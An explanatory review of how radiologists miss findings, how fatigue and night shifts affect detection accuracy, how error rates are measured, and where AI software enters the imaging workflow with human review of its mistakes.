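# Radiologist fatigue, missed findings and human review of AI-assisted imaging

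## How scans are read and where AI enters

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, including X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Radiologists, the doctors who read these images, make errors in an estimated 3 to 5% of cases, according to Knowable Magazine. Some of these errors are misses, or false negatives, in which the radiologist does not report an abnormality that is visible on the image. Long shifts, night work, heavy caseloads and rare diseases may make misses more likely.

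Many hospitals now run artificial intelligence (AI) software over the same images. The software makes mistakes, and hospitals mostly rely on radiologists to catch them. Knowable Magazine describes this as an unfamiliar job for radiologists, who must evaluate a long run of AI decisions, nearly all of them correct, and pick out the few that are wrong. Whether a person can do this well, especially when tired, depends on how radiologists read scans and when they see the AI's output.

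### From the scanner to the report

A doctor requests an examination. A radiographer (in the United States, a technologist) positions the patient, runs the scanner and checks that the images are good enough to read. The images then wait in a reading list, the queue of unread examinations on the radiologist's screen. Departments usually order the list by urgency or time of arrival.

The radiologist opens the examination, reads the referring doctor's question, compares the images with any earlier scans, and searches for abnormalities. A chest X-ray is one or two images, while a CT scan can have hundreds of thin slices to scroll through. Sharp vision covers only a small patch at a time, so the radiologist searches in many separate glances, and some regions get more of them than others. Radiologists make a perceptual error when they never notice a tumour, or look at it without recognising it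 as a finding, and an interpretive error when they notice it but misjudge what it means.

The radiologist then dictates a report, and the referring doctor acts on it. Often no second radiologist looks at the images. When there is a later check, it tends to result from how the department staffs its work. For example, a resident (a radiologist in training) may write a preliminary report that a senior colleague finalises, or a hospital may re-read reports it bought from an outside company.

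Researchers often measure errors by counting discrepancies, which are disagreements between a first report and a later review. This measure is imperfect because the later reader may be the one who is wrong, and a finding that both readers miss produces no discrepancy.

Screening differs from hospital work in ways that affect almost all the evidence on misses. A screening programme invites people without symptoms and checks each image for one thing, such as signs of cancer on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Nearly every case is normal. The reader's main decision is whether to recall the person for further tests. English breast screening uses double reading, in which two readers assess each examination and a rule or a third reader settles their disagreements. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a trial of more than a million women in England in which the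 pairs read batches of about 35 mammograms in succession.

Patients in an emergency department already have symptoms or injuries, and many things could be wrong. A CT scan after a car crash may show a brain haemorrhage, a broken vertebra and a lung nodule unrelated to the crash. Some of these findings need treatment within minutes. Finding one abnormality does not rule out another, so the radiologist has no natural stopping point.

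Researchers can also check whether a scan was read correctly more easily in screening than in emergency and hospital reading. England's breast screening programme runs on a single computer system with regular links to the national cancer registry, so researchers can find out which women turned out to have cancer. Emergency and hospital reading rarely has such good follow-up, which is one reason studies there rely on discrepancies.

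### How studies score a reader

Four numbers describe a set of yes-or-no readings: abnormal cases the reader flags, abnormal cases the reader misses, normal cases the reader flags (false alarms) and normal cases the reader clears. The table gives invented figures for one reader and two lists of 1,000 cases.

| | Screening list | Enriched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cases | 10 | 500 |
| – flagged | 8 | 400 |
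| – missed | 2 | 100 |
| Normal cases | 990 | 500 |
| – flagged (false alarms) | 99 | 50 |
| – cleared | 891 | 450 |
| Share of flagged cases that are abnormal | 8 of 107 (7%) | 400 of 450 (89%) |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, which is 80% on both lists (8 of 10 on the left and 400 of 500 on the right). Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal, which is 90% on both. The lists differ only in prevalence, the share of cases that are abnormal, which is 1% on the left and 50% on the right. As a result, a flag from this reader is much more likely to be correct on the right. When disease is as rare as it is on the left, a human or AI reader with these rates raises far more false alarms than true findings, because there are so many more normal cases.

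The right-hand column shows an enriched test set, a collection of study cases in which abnormalities are far more common than in ordinary practice. Researchers use such sets because they need enough abnormal cases to measure sensitivity. At a prevalence of 1%, each reader would have to go through about 10,000 examinations to see 100 abnormal cases. In one experiment on AI assistance, 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, 60 of which contained a malignant nodule.

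The table is based on the doubtful assumption that the reader behaves the same way on both lists. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton find reasonable evidence that radiologists' behaviour on enriched sets does not carry over to clinical practice. They conclude that the field needs very large studies of ordinary reading.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, which is how suspicious an image must look before the reader calls it abnormal. A reader who lowers the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms, but does not get better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. To measure that ability, researchers ask readers to rate their suspicion on a scale and compute the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the reader gives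 a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In a study by the Prostate Imaging–Cancer AI Consortium, summarised in the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations with and without AI assistance. They rated each examination on a standard scale of suspicion, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as positive. Without AI, sensitivity was 94.3% and specificity 46.7%, so the readers found almost all the significant cancers but also flagged more than half of the cases without one. With AI, sensitivity rose to 96.8% and specificity to 50.1%. A change of threshold alone would have moved these two figures in opposite directions, but both rose, and the AUC accordingly increased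 from 0.882 to 0.916.

### Five places for the software

Computer-aided detection, in which software looks for abnormalities in scans, dates back about 30 years, according to Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies. Developers of the older systems specified by hand which features to look for, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture. Developers now mostly use deep learning, in which the software learns the useful features from large numbers of images. A hospital can place either kind of system at several points in the workflow, and that choice determines what happens after an AI miss (a case where the AI fails to flag an abnormal scan).

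AI can first enter at the reading list, where triage software analyses each scan before a radiologist opens it and moves suspected emergencies up the queue. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product for sale in 2018, for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery, according to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient whose emergency the software misses waits longer but can still be diagnosed. The time savings can be modest. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one clinical deployment in which the mean time to a report on scans showing a clot in the lung fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In a simulation covered by the same review, triage cut the average wait for a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could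 grow unless the department added safeguards, because moving one scan up the queue pushes another down.

The software can also mark the image while the radiologist reads it, which Brady and colleagues call the concurrent-reader mode. The radiologist opens the examination and sees an outline around a suspicious spot, perhaps with a confidence score, before starting to search. The radiologist can still find an abnormality that the software did not mark, unless the missing mark discourages a proper look. The risk is automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output even when the image supports a different conclusion.

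The radiologist may instead read the scan alone first and see the AI's opinion afterwards. *Pulmonary nodules*, a review of small growths in the lung, describes detection software used this way as an aid that prompts the radiologist to recheck particular spots. A more limited version compares the finished report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only where they disagree. If the AI misses a finding, the radiologist's original reading is unchanged.

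Radiologists often call this kind of prompt a "second reader". The term is confusing because in screening, AI can also take the place of one of the two human readers in double reading, with its result counting towards the decision. Ng and colleagues simulated such a scheme on more than 280,000 mammography examinations. If the AI agreed with the first human reader, their result was final; if it disagreed, the case went to a second human. A cancer that both the first reader and the AI missed would therefore never reach another person. A more cautious programme kept both human readers and added the AI after them. If the two humans saw no reason to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, an arbitrator made the final review.

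Finally, the software can clear cases by itself. No radiologist reads the examinations it rates as clearly normal, so nobody can catch what the AI misses. The 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya whom Zając and colleagues interviewed imagined a milder arrangement, in which senior staff concentrate on scans with positive findings and junior colleagues verify those the AI rates as normal. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton hypothesize that removing easy normal cases would make the remaining list harder and perhaps more tiring to read, but that the higher prevalence of abnormal cases might improve sensitivity.

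### How common the tools are

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) belonged to radiology. The total overstates the number of detection tools because new versions of a product get their own entries, and 399 entries are imaging systems such as scanners and ultrasound machines with AI built in, often to improve the picture. Authorisation also does not prove that patients benefit. Almost all the entries reached the market because the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on an earlier version of the list and found only three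 devices evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

The best count of actual AI use comes from the United Kingdom, where the head of every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of departments use AI in some form, up from 69% a year earlier. The most common use is support for image interpretation, at 58% of departments, followed by image acquisition at 41%, prioritisation of the reading list at 26% and report drafting at 11%. The college does not list clearing cases without a radiologist among the uses. In the United States, AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a smaller survey, in which about 47% of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging had AI in place for detecting breast cancer.

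So far, AI tools have done little to reduce workload. In the college's census, 13% of UK departments that use AI for interpretation said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters saw no effect. Prioritisation software did somewhat better, with 23% reporting a reduction. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists, credits triage with reducing burnout, but the census only weakly supports that claim.

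### What "tired" means, and how researchers measure it

Studies of tired radiologists cover several different conditions. Mental fatigue is a reduced ability to perform mental tasks, while physical fatigue affects the muscles. Eye strain, or ocular fatigue, affects vision, which matters because radiologists spend their work looking at screens. Sleepiness is distinct from mental fatigue. A radiologist may be mentally worn out in mid-afternoon without being sleepy, or sleepy at four in the morning after a quiet night. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton note that much of the literature nevertheless treats fatigue and sleepiness as interchangeable.

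Workload, unlike fatigue, is a property of the job. It can mean examinations per shift, images per examination or minutes available for each case. A heavy workload may tire a radiologist, but it may also cause missed findings directly by leaving less time to search. Finding more errors on busy days therefore doesn't show that fatigue caused them.

Most measures of fatigue rely on self-report. Imaging researchers have favoured the Swedish Occupational Fatigue Inventory (SOFI), a questionnaire on which readers rate several aspects of their own state. Others use the Karolinska or Stanford scales, which measure sleepiness at the moment, or the Epworth scale, which measures sleepiness in general. Objective tests include the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, in which people press a button whenever a signal appears and the tester counts the signals they miss.

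Researchers assess eye strain by measuring accommodation or vergence, both of which decline with fatigue. Accommodation is the change in the lens's curvature as the eye shifts focus between near and far. Vergence is the turning of the two eyes in opposite directions to keep a single image.

Studies have mostly not linked these scores to missed findings. In several of the best-known experiments, Krupinski and colleagues compared readings before and after a day of clinical work and recorded SOFI scores and eye strain. They did not test whether readers with the worst scores also missed the most. In one of the experiments, on chest CT, fatigue and eye strain were not consistently higher at the end of the day, so radiologists reading late in the day are not always more fatigued.

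Studies of routine practice usually have no fatigue scores, so they use hours on shift, time of day or number of cases instead. Hospitals record these automatically, which lets researchers analyse millions of examinations. But each measure reflects several factors at once. The eleventh hour of a night shift, for example, combines long hours with lost sleep and a low point in the body's daily rhythm, and the patients who arrive then may differ from those who come by day.

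Some researchers measure fatigue by the fall in accuracy over a session. This measure is closer to what matters for patients, but it cannot show that fatigue caused the fall, because anything else that lowers accuracy late in a session would produce the same result.

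## How often abnormalities are missed, and at which step

Measuring whether fatigue or AI changes how many abnormalities radiologists miss requires a baseline rate, but published rates differ by a factor of about 40. Some researchers report less than 1%, many reviews give 3 to 5%, and others give about 30%. Much of the spread arises because researchers counted different kinds of errors and divided by different totals.

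### Three error rates for one radiologist

The 30% figure goes back to L. Henry Garland, a radiologist in California. *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949) describes a board of three chest specialists and two radiologists comparing X-ray techniques for mass chest surveys. Each member read four sets of films alone. They were astonished to find that they disagreed with one another about apparently simple films, and often with themselves when they read the same film twice.

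Garland's *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959) reported that experienced radiologists missed disease on about 30% of the chest films that showed it. They also reported disease on about 2% of the films that showed none.

Garland explained how the same readings can produce two different error rates. Suppose a reader gets 100 films, 10 of them abnormal. The reader misses three of the abnormal films and raises false alarms on two of the normal ones. That is five errors in 100 films, or 5%. But the films were read to find the 10 patients with disease, and the reader missed 30% of them.

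The 3 to 5% figure comes from later studies that divided errors by all examinations, most of which were normal. In one, University of Texas researchers reviewed readings from six community hospitals and found a mean error rate of 4.4%. The radiologist Leonard Berlin averaged studies of both types. Brady (2016) cites him in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* for error rates of 3 to 5% in daily practice and 30% in retrospective studies.

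The lowest miss rates come from hospitals that count only the errors someone later noticed. Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, searched the reports on 135,251 examinations at a Japanese hospital for wording such as "looking back", "retrospective" and "addendum". They found 962 abnormalities that an earlier report had left out, equal to 0.71% of examinations. The true number is almost certainly higher, because this method counts a miss only if someone looks at the old images again, spots the finding and writes it down. Noguchi and colleagues note that doctors are often reluctant to record a colleague's mistake.

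All three rates can describe the same radiologist. The table scales Garland's example up to 10,000 examinations, 1,000 of them abnormal, and adds a hypothetical figure for how many misses someone later records.

| Errors counted | Number | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 300 | 1,000 abnormal examinations | 30% |
| Misses and false alarms | 500 | 10,000 examinations | 5% |
| Misses that someone later records | 70 | 10,000 examinations | 0.7% |

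The 5% error rate depends on how many examinations are abnormal as well as on the radiologist. If 40% of examinations were abnormal and the radiologist still missed 30% of those abnormalities, misses alone would cause errors on 12% of all examinations.

Writers who repeat these numbers often leave out the denominator. *Let us talk about mistakes* presents Garland's 30% as the rate at which readers disagreed with one another, while *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) gives an error rate of 33% of abnormal films, judged against an expert consensus. The figures are too weak to support Waite and colleagues' conclusion that the error rate has not improved in seven decades. Each group of researchers chose its own test cases, and readers in a modern CT study may have to find much smaller lesions than a chest film could show in 1949.

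The rate also depends on how serious a disagreement must be to count. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants (senior radiologists) checked 993 CT and MRI scans that residents had reported overnight. They recorded discrepancies equal to 14.5% of the scans, but rated only 1.8% as major and 5.6% as serious enough to alter the patient's treatment.

Radiologists reading modern scans still disagree with their own earlier readings, as the members of Garland's board did. Brady describes a study in which three abdominal specialists reinterpreted 60 CT scans without seeing the earlier reports. They had major discrepancies with a colleague's report in 26% of comparisons and with their own earlier report in 32%.

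### A direct count on 1,006 radiographs

*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) avoided several of these problems. The researchers collected 1,006 X-ray examinations of injured limbs, shoulders and pelvises from routine practice in Finland. Specialists had reported 506 and residents 500. Two radiologists with 20 and 25 years of experience then read every image without knowing the original findings, and the researchers compared the original reports with the pair's consensus.

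The first published version swapped sensitivity and specificity because the statistics software treated the code for "no fracture" as disease. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *Correction* and changed the number of false alarms from 31 to 32, but the main conclusions did not change.

In the corrected version, the original readers missed 67 findings. The paper's miss rate of 6.7% is a share of all 1,006 examinations, including the normal ones. Among the 41% that were abnormal, the readers missed roughly one in seven (a sensitivity of 86%). Specificity was 92%. The two experts judged that 44 of the misses had affected the patient's care.

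The experts also sorted the abnormal examinations into 310 obvious and 103 subtle ones. Specialists missed 4.9% of the obvious cases and 33% of the subtle ones, while residents missed 8.4% and 51%. A researcher could therefore have reported that the same specialists missed 5% or 33% of abnormal cases, depending on whether the cases chosen were obvious or subtle. Differences in case difficulty probably explain part of the gap between Garland's 30% and the lower miss rate in Finland.

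The Finnish figures are also limited, because the two experts may have missed some fractures themselves and most patients had no follow-up scan that could have revealed such errors.

### Search, recognition and decision

When a finding is absent from a report, the radiologist may never have seen it (a perceptual error) or may have seen it and dismissed it (an interpretive error). Brady puts perceptual errors at 60 to 80% of all errors and interpretive errors, which he calls cognitive, at 20 to 40%. These shares are uncertain because, as Waite and colleagues explain, few studies track radiologists' eyes, so in practice researchers label nearly every omission perceptual.

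Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they classified the misses. A miss was a search error if the reader's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. It was a recognition error if the gaze rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, because they assumed that the reader had failed to pick the nodule out from its surroundings. It was a decision error if the gaze stayed longer and the reader still reported nothing.

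About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at or near most of the nodules they missed. A decision error counts as a miss because the finding never reaches the report, but it is closer to an interpretive error than to a failure to see. If the same split held elsewhere, many omissions that researchers classify as perceptual would be misjudgements.

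The split depends on the cut-offs researchers choose. Waite and colleagues give cut-offs of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image, and a longer cut-off turns some decision errors into recognition errors. The 2.8-degree figure is also an approximation. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which observers saw a chest X-ray for 300 milliseconds, about one glance. Their detection rate fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from the point they were looking at, so people can sometimes detect a nodule well outside the circle that Kundel and Nodine drew. A long gaze also doesn't prove that the reader consciously considered and rejected the spot.

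Kundel and Nodine worked with flat X-rays, but on a CT scan the reader must search through depth as well as across the image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe's team tracked the eye movements of 24 radiologists as they looked for nodules in chest CT scans. Some, whom the team called drillers, kept their eyes on one region while scrolling through the whole stack of slices, then did the same for another region. Others, called scanners, looked all over each slice and moved slowly through the stack. There were not enough data to show which method was better.

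Wolfe's results suggest that search errors make up a larger share of misses on CT than on ordinary X-rays. Readers may find it harder to track where they have looked in a stack of slices. Decision errors may be less common on CT because the slices separate structures that overlap on an X-ray, which makes a nodule easier to judge once the reader has found it.

The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors vary with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in one form of CT colonography, where the reader watches a simulated flight through the bowel, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. In a layered form of mammography, search and recognition errors were equally common for tiny calcium deposits, but recognition errors dominated for masses. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer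 performance*, a review of lung cancer studies, found that radiologists rarely missed a lesion without having looked at it.

Wu and Wolfe cite a CT study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, yet that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Experts learn which areas they can skip. They occasionally miss a nodule in those areas, but searching everything would take much longer.

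### Satisfaction of search

A radiologist who finds one abnormality becomes less likely to report a second one in the same image. Researchers have called this effect satisfaction of search since the 1960s, when they thought that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking.

According to Brady, Kim and Mansfield reviewed 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre and attributed 22% to satisfaction of search. The only larger category, at 42%, was visible abnormalities that the radiologist failed to report for no identifiable reason. The errors came from meetings about problem cases, so the percentages may differ in everyday work. Reviewers also cannot be sure that reporting one finding caused the radiologist to miss another. An experimenter would have to present the same abnormality with and without a second one to show that.

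Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review such experiments in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* and find only partial support for the original explanation. Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists on chest X-rays and found that they searched for just as long when an image contained several abnormalities as when it contained one. Another team found shorter searches, but its radiologists had 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. In laboratory tests with simpler images, most people kept looking after finding the first target. Those who gave up sooner did miss more, so early stopping probably accounts for some errors.

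Another explanation is that finding one target primes people to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, participants missed fewer second targets when the second target resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so priming cannot be the whole cause.

The third explanation is that the first target continues to occupy attention and memory. In one experiment, people found more second targets when the first target disappeared from the screen once they had found it. Adamo and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly tested this explanation on radiologists. If it is correct, a reader could search the whole image and still miss the second finding, and a reminder to keep looking would help little.

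### A gorilla in the lung

People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people closely watching a ball game often failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit walking through it.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe adapted the idea for radiologists, using the 24 whose eye movements they were tracking as they did the familiar task of searching chest CT scans for lung nodules. They inserted a picture of a gorilla across five slices of the last scan. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, give its size as 48 times that of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it.

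The experiment does not measure how often radiologists miss real disease. The researchers used a gorilla instead of a real abnormality, gave each radiologist only one chance to report it, and asked them to look for nodules. Wolfe also points out that the gorilla was large, dark and irregular, while the nodules were small, round and white, so the radiologists were looking for features the gorilla lacked. The result is still relevant to hospital work, because a radiologist checking a scan for lung cancer should also report a broken rib.

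### Visible to a reviewer who knows the outcome

An omission counts as a miss only if someone judges that the finding was visible. That person often already knows that the patient turned out to have cancer, and perhaps where. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an outcome that one would have predicted it. Pesapane and colleagues compare it to a *Where's Wally?* picture, in which Wally is hard to find until someone points him out and then seems obvious.

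A 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, which Brady lists, measured how knowing about a later cancer affects what reviewers see. Reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer was later detected by mammography before anyone could feel it. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know what had happened later, and in 75% when they did. Without that knowledge, they therefore missed nearly half of the cancers that looked visible in hindsight.

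Even the 41% may overstate what ordinary screening would find, because people who read old mammograms for a study have reason to suspect that some show cancer. In another study on Brady's list, 90% of the lung cancers that an X-ray screening programme detected were visible in retrospect on earlier films, in one case from 53 months before. That percentage is not a fair measure of how often the original readers failed.

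Hindsight inflates miss rates in studies that start from a known cancer and work backwards. Counts like Noguchi and colleagues' err in both directions, because some later readers call a barely visible finding a miss and many real misses are never recorded. Huhtanen and colleagues largely avoided hindsight bias, because their experts read the X-rays without seeing the original report.

### Which misses a second look could catch

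A second look should help most with search errors, if it covers the places the first one skipped. The original radiologist may not know where those are. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A radiologist who searches again may therefore repeat the same path, while a colleague may take a different one. A mark on a specific spot, from a person or software, could also help.

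To correct a recognition or decision error, the reader needs to reconsider a place they have already looked at. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski used eye tracking to show radiologists the spots they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. According to Wu and Wolfe, this feedback had a positive effect. It cannot help with a finding the reader never looked at. A colleague can correct a decision error by judging the same spot differently, but one who only has a lower threshold for calling something abnormal will also raise more false alarms.

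A fresh look may reduce satisfaction of search. In a laboratory study that Adamo and colleagues describe, people saw a search display again a little later with the first target removed. They then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been the only one. The nearest equivalent in radiology would be a second reader who does not know what the first reader found, though this is an inference from much simpler images.

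In Kim and Mansfield's collection, 6% of errors arose because a radiologist relied uncritically on an earlier report and repeated its mistake. Pesapane and colleagues therefore advise radiologists to look at the images and reach their own conclusions before opening old reports.

Two independent readers can still miss the same thing. The Finnish specialists missed 33% of subtle abnormalities. If their misses were unrelated, two specialists would both miss about 11%, but the real figure is probably higher because the faintest fractures are difficult for everyone. In the gorilla experiment, there was a 69% chance that neither of two radiologists picked at random from the 24 had reported the gorilla, so adding a second reader with the same narrow task would have helped little.

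## What long days and night shifts do to detection

A radiologist who spots a fracture at nine in the morning might miss the same fracture after a full day's reading or at the end of a night shift. Some researchers test this by giving readers sets of cases when they are fresh and again when they are tired. Others count discrepancies in hospital records by hour and by shift. The experiments hold the cases constant but involve a few dozen readers at most. Hospital records cover up to millions of examinations, though the patients and staff differ from one hour to the next.

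There are also few experiments. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a systematic review by Stec and colleagues, who searched for research on fatigue in medical imaging up to January 2017 and found 27 papers. Ten were original studies and 14 were reviews.

### Before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 40 readers, half residents and half attending radiologists, who have finished their training. Each read 60 bone examinations, 30 of which showed a fracture, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Because each reader was tested both times, differences in skill between readers could not explain the drop in detection accuracy.

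The average AUC fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it. This means the readers' ratings would put a randomly chosen fracture case and normal case in the wrong order 11.5% of the time before work and 14.8% after. That is about three more mistakes per 100 pairs, a 29% increase. The AUC itself fell by just under 4%, which is roughly how Krupinski (2014) describes the loss in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. After work the readers also focused their eyes less accurately and reported more fatigue. According to Brady, the residents' detection declined more than the attending radiologists' did.

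Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell then repeated the test with CT, where the reader scrolls through a stack of images instead of looking at a still one. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, 22 attending radiologists and 22 residents searched chest scans for a single lung nodule before and after a working day. Accuracy across all 44 readers fell by a statistically significant amount, while search time did not change.

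Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the attending radiologists showed no such decline. Waite and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects against fatigue, and they cite another study in which more time at work lowered performance on CT only among residents with less than two years' experience. The idea is plausible, but researchers would have to compare the two groups' changes directly, because a significant drop in only one group does not show that the groups differ.

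Krupinski and colleagues report that fatigue ratings and eye strain both rose after work, which conflicts with Taylor-Phillips and Stinton's account of the same experiment.

A third experiment used CT scans of patients with multiple injuries. In *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography examination*, Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues (2017) gave the scans to 20 radiologists who had just done eight hours of clinical work, and compared them with 20 rested radiologists from an earlier study. The two groups were about equally accurate on major fractures (AUC 0.945 for the tired readers and 0.944 for the rested ones), but the tired readers were significantly less accurate on subtle fractures. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton mention only the result for major fractures. Even a tired reader is unlikely to miss a large, displaced fracture, so a study that tests only obvious injuries could easily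 find no effect of fatigue.

This comparison is weaker than the other two because the tired and rested groups were different people. The tired readers may have been worse at finding subtle fractures to begin with.

All three experiments also confound the amount of work with the time of day, because radiologists who have finished a day's reading are tested in the late afternoon. Separating the two effects would require a comparison group tested at the same hour without having worked. Older research does not help much. Brady notes that some studies in the 1970s and 1980s found that radiologists detected fewer lung nodules on chest X-rays at the end of the day, while others found no change.

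### After a night shift

The largest drop in accuracy appeared in a small experiment on night work. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested five faculty radiologists and seven residents twice, once at 8 am, an hour after a nine-hour night shift, and once at 4 pm on a normal working day. They balanced the order of the sessions so that practice would not favour either. In each session, the radiologists read 20 bone X-rays with no time limit, 15 of which showed a moderate to subtle fracture.

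| | 4 pm, day shift | 8 am, after a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures missed | 56 of 180 (31%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| False alarms on normal images | 4 of 60 (7%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Mean AUC, faculty | 0.957 | 0.863 |
| Mean AUC, residents | 0.903 | 0.765 |
| Mean AUC, all readers | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| Mean viewing time per case | 24.8 seconds | 35.9 seconds |

Eleven of the 12 readers did worse after the night shift, but the size of the drop varied widely. One faculty member fell from 0.942 to 0.678, another fell from 0.936 to 0.927, and one resident scored 0.558 after the shift, barely better than chance. The twelfth reader, a faculty member, improved slightly. These individual scores are imprecise because 15 fractures and five normal images give only 75 fracture-normal pairs to rank.

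Hanna and colleagues call the 4 pm session "not fatigued", although it came eight hours into a nine-hour shift, when readers are in much the same state as Krupinski's readers after a day of work. If a day's reading already lowers accuracy, the gap between a fresh radiologist and one coming off a night shift would be larger than the table shows.

The AUC fell by 0.120 after a night shift in one experiment and by 0.033 after a day's work in the other, but this doesn't establish that a night shift does three or four times the damage. Hanna and colleagues, who studied the night shift, had 12 readers and 20 images, all of bones, and such a small study can easily overestimate an effect. Their readers were between 28 and 43 years old, and all but one were men. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of lost sleep from that of the body clock or of nine hours of reading.

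### How tired readers search

Hanna and colleagues tracked the radiologists' eyes to find out why accuracy fell. After the night shift, the radiologists made 60% more fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) and took 14.9 seconds to first look at the fracture, compared with 11.1 seconds in the day session. They missed more even though they spent 45% longer on each case, so they were not simply rushing. However, they knew they were being watched and had no queue of patients waiting. Hanna and colleagues suggest that radiologists who must keep up their pace in a busy reading room might do even worse.

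After a night shift, the readers looked longer at the fractures they reported than they did in the day session, but for less time at the ones they missed, an average of 547 milliseconds instead of 689. Kundel and Nodine's cut-off classes a miss as a recognition error if the reader looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if they looked for longer. Night work may therefore shift misses from decision errors towards recognition errors, but each average includes misses of both kinds.

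Ordinary working days have not produced such clear changes in search. In *Impact of Radiologists' Fatigue on Visual Search*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012) tracked the eye movements of six radiologists as they read 15 bone X-rays before and after a day's work. Viewing times were 7 to 13% longer at the end of the day, depending on the type of case, but neither this difference nor the change in how soon the readers first looked at a fracture was statistically significant. Krupinski and colleagues concluded that worse search does not explain the decline in accuracy, but they had only six readers and could easily have missed a moderate effect. In her 2014 review, Krupinski mentions the longer times but not that they might have been due to chance.

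Fatigue appeared to have a different effect in the multiple-injury experiment, where rested readers spent longer on scans with more injuries and tired readers did not. The two groups spent about the same time on scans without a fracture. They differed when the scan contained a subtle fracture, and differed most when it also contained a major injury. Tired readers may have cut short the extra checking that a complicated scan needs. However, fatigue did not worsen the effect of a second injury on detection.

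### Whether the most tired readers miss the most

In the night-shift experiment, readers' scores on all five parts of the SOFI fatigue questionnaire were worse after the shift. But neither Hanna and colleagues nor Krupinski's group reported whether the readers with the worst scores lost the most accuracy. Hospitals therefore can't use these experiments to set a fatigue score above which a radiologist should stop reading.

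Signs of fatigue can also appear without any loss of accuracy. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, 23 readers each read 40 screening cases in tomosynthesis, the layered form of mammography. Their blinks became longer during the session, a sign of fatigue, but they were as accurate at the end as at the beginning. The session was much shorter than a working day, so longer blinks may be an early sign of later errors, but they may also have little to do with errors.

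### Errors by the hour in clinical records

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study in which Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 reports by ten residents who were working more than ten hours in a row overnight. The researchers compared the residents' preliminary reports with the final ones and counted major discrepancies, meaning those that could have affected the patient. The rate was about 2% in the last two hours of the shift and 1% before that.

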